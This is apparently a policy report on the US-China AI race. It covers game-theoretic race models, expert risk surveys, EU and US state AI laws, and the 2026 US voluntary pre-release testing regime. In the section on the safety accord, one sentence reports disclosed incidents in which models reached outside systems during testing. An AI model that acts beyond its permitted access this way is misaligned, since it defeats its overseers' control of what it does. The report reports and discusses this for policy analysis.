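For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a danger below 1.8 and for a danger above it.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 7 | 7 |
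| Accelerates | Normal pace | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 6 | 4 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 4.2 | 2.2 |

When the danger, *c*, is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When *c* is 3, it does best to match its rival, whether the rival keeps a normal pace or accelerates. The countries' technology and rewards are the same in both cases. Governments can't observe the danger in advance, so their beliefs about it determine which of these two games they are playing.

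*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once disaster is likely enough. The chance of disaster must reach 10% if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

The turning point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a country that expects its rival to pause has no fear of losing. That fear matters when the country is unsure whether its rival will pause. In the essay's model, with a 20% chance of disaster, winning valued at 1 and disaster at −9, a country that values losing at −1 should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If it values losing at −10, slightly worse than a disaster, it needs to be 81% sure. Leaders who believe that defeat is worse than an accident can still want a mutual pause, but they need much stronger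 evidence that the other side is keeping to it. How to verify a pause is therefore a central question for any talks between the United States and China.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival about to lose the race might start a war to prevent it, and a hurried developer might lose control of the system. They call this situation a trust dilemma. Their argument is strongest against people who expect AI to have the most extreme effects. A government that expects large but ordinary economic gains can reject both the decisive advantage and the extreme danger, and the prisoner's dilemma may better describe its situation.

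### What experts and history suggest

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts judged severity only for risks in their own fields, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

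Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts put the chance that competition leads to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at about 7% with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Their estimate for AI concentrating power had more room to fall, but dropped only from 18% to 11%, so they may think that competition is easier to manage.

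The study counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and the second is a much lower bar. Experts on a risk tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The study is good evidence that specialists take racing seriously, but because the question covered competition between companies as well as states, it is weak evidence about how much of the danger comes from governments.

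The history of the atomic bomb partly fits the models, in which states accept a shared danger to avoid losing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the American bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but according to Stafford and colleagues some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. They attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. Yet the project continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the test. The United States was still at war with Japan, and its enormous programme was close to completion.

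Cold War cases also suggest that competition between states makes dangerous technology less safe. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking first, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war. Eisenhower's decision is the clearer example, because he deliberately chose speed over safety. The laboratory accidents could have had other causes, such as poor management, and historians can't know how much safer either programme would have been without a rival.

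### What the models leave out

The 2013 model assumes that teams can't take capability from each other. If a follower could steal or copy the leader's work, the capability gap (Δ) would shrink, and the leader would have to give up some safety to stay ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, copying can also turn a follower with no chance of winning into a capable and reckless one, although copying that closes the gap completely may calm a hostile race.

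*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the follower's copying explicitly. The follower gains more slowly as it has less left to copy, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead alone would suggest. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying when the leader stops, a six-month lead lasts about 8.3 months, compared with 12 months if copying ended at once. For the lead to last 12 months, copying would have to supply about 80% of the follower's progress. Gan's main scenario uses a figure close to 80%, derived from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take a year rather than from a measurement of how much China copies.

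In the same model, limiting only the leader's monthly risk while the follower raced made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, but made a catastrophe more likely overall. The limit slowed the leader late in the race, so the follower caught up when AI was most dangerous. By contrast, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cut the overall risk from 80% to 29%. These percentages come from a scenario in which the danger was deliberately set high, and they assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both. Even so, the timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length.

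Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their countries' developers. In practice, a company also races against others in its own country. An American developer may be months ahead of China but only days ahead of another American developer, and the smaller lead limits how careful it can be. A national lead doesn't make any one company safer unless something stops competition between the companies from using up the extra time. A rule that binds all of them could do this, because it would slow each company without changing their order. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a two-country race, acknowledges that it omits private companies and smaller states.

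**Domestic politics.** The models represent a country as one person with steady aims. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. Politicians can campaign more easily on a visible lead than on an accident that didn't happen. Voters can also push towards caution. In polling that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

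Some safety work doesn't slow AI development, because it makes systems more reliable and harder to hack, which customers and armed forces want. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that risk management is a core part of competing in AI. Abraham and colleagues add that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the country responsible.

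Safety measures that don't slow development could make disaster much less likely, as a small change to the 2013 model shows. Suppose that the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow either team. With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader can then stay ahead with safety of 0.5 instead of 0.2, because the follower gains nothing by going below 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. A minimum standard of 0.3 that both countries enforced would have the same effect.

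Making a technology safer can also lead states to use it sooner. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Just above that level, the follower may do better by waiting. Lowering the risk from slightly over 17% to slightly under it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements eventually reduce the overall chance of disaster. When hostility is high, even modest improvements help, because states may already be willing to deploy the dangerous version.

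## Do safety rules slow a country's AI industry?

The main safety laws for frontier models probably slow developers very little, because none of them requires developers to get government permission before releasing a model. Nobody has measured the effect directly. Rules on sensitive uses of AI look more expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and the EU has postponed its rules of this kind until 2027 and 2028.

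### What the main laws require

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and enforcement with fines began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament's research service updated this timeline in October 2026.

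As adopted in 2024, the Act requires these providers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

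California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (summarized in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

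New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, including the thresholds, but has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to name their main owners and creates a state office that can write further rules. These details come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
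|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
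| Approval before release | No | No | No |

The EU and state laws differ far more in their penalties than in their duties. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue. A fine of that size would matter little to a developer that believed it was about to lose a race. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and on what officials learn from the reports than on fear of a fine.

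Both state laws require a developer to publish a report before it releases a new frontier model. Wiley notes that a system card, which leading developers already publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains the required information. New York can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

### Compliance costs in money and time

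The best-known cost estimates concern the EU's "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire and AI that serves as a safety component in a machine. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects extra costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for some of them. Song (2026), in the Korean outlet Wikitree, puts the cost at about €29,300 per system per year. For a company with €1 million in revenue and one such system, €40,400 is about 4% of revenue, but it would be negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a frontier model.

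Those figures are forecasts, since the high-risk rules don't yet apply to anyone. Experience in banking suggests that small firms do bear a larger share. Abiri (2025) argues for regulating AI in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, but acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Nine in ten small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some types of mortgages and credit.

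Time matters more than money to a country trying to keep a lead. American drug regulators took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law let them charge companies fees to fund reviews, and about 9.9 months in recent years. Abiri rightly cites this as evidence that good procedures can speed up approval. But a 9.9-month review would still be longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI.

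China has tried a system closer to requiring approval. Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so part of the first delay came from setting up a new system. The comparison suggests that a government worried about its lead should focus more on whether developers must wait for a regulator's decision than on how many duties a law contains.

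### Has regulation held Europe back?

Companies have released some AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American release in October 2024, and attributed the delay to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The delays hurt European users, but they came from privacy and competition law, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies also choose which reason to give for a delay, and blaming a law they oppose may help them change it.

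A delayed product launch also doesn't mean that the local AI industry has slowed. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so OpenAI and Google have the same duties there as France's Mistral. A European developer may still suffer more, because it earns more of its revenue at home and has fewer lawyers.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford tried to separate regulation from other causes of Europe's technology gap. According to Abiri's summary, Bradford concluded that shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets explain much more of the gap than digital regulation does. Bradford accepts that compliance costs are real, especially for smaller firms. The analysis compares institutions across a continent and does not statistically estimate what each cause contributed. The causes are also hard to separate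 because the same countries tend to have several of them at once. Energy supply may also matter. In a 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic warned that a shortage of power for data centres could force American developers to move abroad.

American companies already led in 2023, two years before the AI Act imposed any duty on the makers of general-purpose models. This timing supports Bradford on one point, that the Act's duties can't have created that lead. Older privacy rules, or investors' expectations of the Act, might still have contributed to it.

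Investment totals are weak evidence of whether safety rules slow a country's AI industry. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to figures in Abiri, and China had the stricter national rules for chatbots. But the totals leave out state funding, which is important in China, and the two countries differ in almost everything else that affects investment.

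California offers a better test because SB 53 puts some duties on all frontier developers but the heaviest duties only on those with revenue above a threshold. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below that threshold, before and after January 2026, to estimate the burden of the heavier duties. But so few companies train frontier models that one unusual firm could determine the result.

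### How competitiveness changed the EU's rules

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

The amendment delays those rules by 16 months for sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that this made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards that companies need.

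Politicians also presented the amendment as protection for European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act overregulation, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real because the EU only bought itself time. That is a fair description of the new dates but less so of the rest of the amendment, which extends relief for small companies to some medium-sized ones, weakens the duty to train staff in AI, and moves most AI in machinery to separate rules. The amendment also bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so it isn't simply deregulation.

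The delay could have effects that last beyond the new start dates. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Sixteen more months therefore allow more products to qualify for this exemption, which also gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone.

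The omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in force, so Europe's main concession to competitiveness went to companies that use AI or build it into products, not to the few that develop frontier models.

### The American dispute over state laws

Competition with China had a more direct influence in the United States. The federal government tests some models before release, but Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Republican governors had joined the opposition, citing child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026).

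Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and again failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order in favour of federal preemption, meaning federal rules that override state ones. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' broadband grants. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the president still needed a court or Congress to do that.

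Neither has settled the matter. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. This was the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, and the case continues over what remains. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no sign by mid-June that the White House had itself sued a state under the order or withheld money. States had introduced more AI bills than in the year before. Illinois has since passed a law for large developers, and the bill that reached its governor required independent audits.

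The federal proposals have become stricter. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without adding federal ones. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would block state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group still thought the draft did too little (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted federal preemption along with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed none of these by late October.

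Companies' complaint about conflicting state laws is reasonable for those that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where states have passed many different laws, but it is weak for developers of frontier models. California's and New York's frontier laws use the same thresholds and largely the same wording, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

State politicians had already softened their own frontier AI laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a year before signing SB 53. New York's legislature originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and technology companies had lobbied hard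 for changes.

### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Abiri argues against dropping safety rules to get ahead in AI. The article's title, a play on the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction, refers to countries that each do this and all become less secure. Abiri says that giving up the rules makes sense only if three things are true: a temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead, the rules cause a delay large enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away.

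Abiri disputes the first premise by noting that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But this shows only that each model's lead is temporary. American companies have stayed ahead overall by producing better models.

A single delay shortens a country's lead once, while a rule that permanently slows research shortens it further every year. Suppose that two countries would otherwise progress at the same pace, the follower copies nothing, and the leader adopts a rule that slows its research by 5%. Its lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year, so a six-month lead lasts ten years. If the rule slows research by 25%, the lead lasts two years.

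The second premise is where Abiri has the most evidence, though not much of it concerns AI laws:

- In Britain's "regulatory sandbox", where financial companies test products under a regulator's supervision, participants raised 15% more funding. The regulator chose who took part, however, and a sandbox makes entry easier instead of adding duties.
- IBM reported that data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data for use by 58%. These were the company's own figures about its own programme.
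- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth. Abiri presents this as early evidence on AI regulation, but the question was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.
- Reviews of environmental rules found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small and that some encouraged innovation. This is the broadest evidence, but polluting industries rarely compete over a lead of a few months.

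These cases refute the claim that rules always slow an industry down, but they can't show how much a particular AI law does so. Abiri has stronger evidence when correcting a claim about China. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies" and that China would obviously not do the same. But China had had binding rules for generative AI since 2023.

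Whether the third premise holds depends on what a rule prevents. Rules that protect model weights from theft help preserve a lead, and both state laws require large developers to describe how they protect their weights. Rules against accidents protect the country that adopts them even if its rivals have none. The effect of rules against misuse depends more on other countries, because a terrorist or hacker can use the least protected model that is good enough, including a foreign open-weight one. Safeguards on American models therefore give full protection against such people only until an unprotected model catches up. That gives defenders some time, but Abiri is too confident that domestic regulation can address the spread of dangerous abilities.

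### The best case for deregulation

Supporters of deregulation can accept that well-designed rules impose little burden and still doubt that legislatures will write them. The EU passed rules for high-risk AI, failed to produce the standards companies needed to comply, and then admitted the burden was heavier than it expected. Colorado replaced its law before companies had to comply with it. Abiri agrees that poor regulation does harm, so the disagreement is partly about how often governments regulate poorly.

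They can also argue that these laws are cheap to comply with because they require so little. SB 53 lets each developer decide what level of danger is unacceptable, and no official can stop a release under it. A law that would reliably keep a dangerous model off the market has to give somebody the power to block its release, and companies would then have to wait for a decision. If so, the low cost of SB 53 is weak evidence of what rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe would cost.

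This is a good argument against treating today's laws as proof that safety rules don't slow AI progress. But strong rules need not be ruinous, because much depends on what they delay. Lifland's estimates suggest that postponing one training run by six weeks sets progress back only days, while making developers wait before using each new model in their own research could set it back months. A government could require a short review before public release and let research continue during it. This would delay customers' access, and the company's income from them, more than it delayed progress at the frontier.

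### Do rules speed up adoption?

One of the AI Act's first stated aims is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The reasoning is that buyers often can't tell a reliable AI system from a bad one, so they may avoid both. A rule that removes bad systems, or a certificate that identifies good ones, could then increase sales. Australia has nevertheless decided against mandatory rules.

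Suppose a hospital would gain €200,000 from a diagnostic tool that works and lose €300,000 from one that doesn't. If it thinks half of such tools work, it can expect to lose €50,000 and won't buy one. If certification raises that share to 80%, it can expect to gain €100,000. It will then buy the tool even if the seller raises the price by €40,400, the Commission's highest estimate of compliance costs. But a hospital that already trusted 80% of the tools would have bought one anyway, and the rule only makes it pay more. Rules should therefore help most where mistakes are expensive and quality is hard to judge, as in medicine, and least for a writing assistant that anyone can try for free.

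There is little evidence that safety rules help a country's AI companies win customers by building trust. Technical standards would give buyers the clearest signal, because the EU AI Act presumes that a system built to them complies with the law, but nearly all of them are unfinished. American businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models largely because they are cheap and capable, despite official security warnings, so price evidently matters more than trust to many buyers.

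The EU's delay may provide a better test. From December 2027 until August 2028, high-risk rules will cover sensitive uses such as hiring but not AI built into regulated products. Researchers could compare how quickly adoption grows in the two groups, although companies that rush to sell systems before the deadline would distort the comparison.

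## Why did the United States begin testing AI models before release?

The Trump administration embraced pre-release testing in spring 2026 because a new AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Fear of losing the lead over China didn't stop the tests, but it helped keep them voluntary and shorten the time allowed for them from 90 days to 30.

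### From repeal to Mythos

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 made companies share some safety test results for the largest models. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The new Trump administration attacked this approach as burdensome (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*), and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Companies no longer had to report anything, but the government's testing institute continued under a new name, CAISI, and companies could still give it models voluntarily.

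On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but the maintainers of all three programs have since patched the flaws.

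Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their software first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its abilities within about a month, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so one company limiting access to its own model could not protect anyone for long.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes federal agencies scrambling to get access to the model. Software flaws were already among the AI risks with the strongest evidence. Officials who dismissed talk of human extinction could act on Mythos without accepting any forecast about future AI.

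### The testing agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements too. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model's refusal to help with an attack doesn't show whether it is able to. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

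Sources at the leading developers told Axios that the companies cooperated because they wanted to avoid harsher measures and to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer systems.

CAISI has little money for this work. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, while Anthropic promised its partners free use of Mythos worth ten times that amount. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that Goldman cites, considers CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

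The day after the agreements, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the administration was studying a much stronger measure, an order under which developers would release future models only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market.

### The order Trump declined to sign

The order officials drafted was far milder. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with others. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

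According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also pressed for the cancellation. Gizmodo cites a Politico report that gives a different reason: several chief executives couldn't attend and would have sent deputies.

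Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law scholars who supported the order, accept that a 90-day review has a real drawback. They also doubt that CAISI could handle the work, citing the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, CAISI would be reviewing about six models at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

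Trump's supporters disagreed about the order. Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign it. Days before the ceremony, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory tests.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Much of it concerns the government's own defences, and it sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with testing. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for these steps:

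1. Several agencies develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
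5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so a model could be dangerous in another way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, without becoming a covered model. CAISI's separate agreements deal with national security risks more broadly. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have the model to themselves.

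### What each side won

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with winning the 30-day limit, voluntary participation and a restriction to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, another White House economic official, also pushed for the clause against licensing. But the leaked May draft already contained most of these provisions.

| | May draft | Signed order |
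|---|---|---|
| Longest government access before release to partners | 90 days | 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Benchmarks | Classified | Classified |

The officials who wanted testing therefore kept nearly everything they had sought except the 60 days. They got a formal role for the government, a threshold set by the NSA and a say in who receives new models first. Some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but "lost the war".

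The 60-day difference between a 30-day and a 90-day review could matter because estimates of the American lead usually count from a model's public release. If a review delayed every American frontier model by 30 days, the public lead would shrink by 30 days in total, from 93 days to 63 by Raschka's estimate. A 90-day review would have cut it to three days. Under larger estimates, the delay would take up a smaller share of the lead, and Chinese developers couldn't copy a model while it was waiting for release.

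Developers could continue their research during a review if they kept using the new model themselves, but the framework may prevent that. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, and that developers would have to keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. If these limits stop researchers from using a new model to build the next one, they would have the larger, recurring effect that Lifland estimated for waiting periods.

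### The framework in use

Testing continued while officials worked out the details. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In late June, the White House publicly urged Meta, which had held out, to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and others at a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August.

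The administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but told the companies it would not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already suggested edits to a draft. The people who described the framework to Axios said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

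In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

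The clearest case of the government changing a release happened outside the framework. After the June export-control order against Anthropic, officials worked with the company on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the models returned. Forlini describes no similar change to GPT-5.6 or Google's model. The reviews may have led to unannounced fixes, but because the benchmarks are secret and the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed easily, was changed in response or received little scrutiny.

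### Trump's statements and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's public remarks changed more than the policy did. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and he said AI companies should police themselves.

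The accord does address a weakness in the June order, under which government review begins when a model is nearly ready for release. That is too late to prevent incidents like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, in which models reached outside systems during testing. The accord's controls apply from training onwards.

On 4 October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It will consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Sacks, Vance and Bessent. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds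 that the task force must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump had previously denied the gravest danger and now accepted that AI needs some management, but he still insisted, as he had in May, that safety measures must not lose the country its lead.

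### Is voluntary testing too weak?

Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". CSIS also doubts it will change what companies do, since five leading developers had already agreed to CAISI's tests. Developers can decline to take part, and the order doesn't let officials stop a release, even if the test results alarm them.

Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend. Because nobody can recall published weights, a check before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Supporters can reply that the most capable American models are closed. By testing those models, officials can learn what open ones may be able to do some months later, but these tests can't keep a dangerous open model from the public.

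Supporters have a better answer to the objection that the reviews are voluntary. Just Security argues that courts would have blocked a mandatory licence because Congress has not passed a law the president could base it on. In the meantime, voluntary reviews give officials practice and some knowledge of what is coming. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that without an orderly process, a White House facing an AI-driven cyberattack would improvise and probably overreach.

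### Is it a licence in disguise?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the White House's AI framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* uses the word "voluntold" for companies that the government has told to volunteer.

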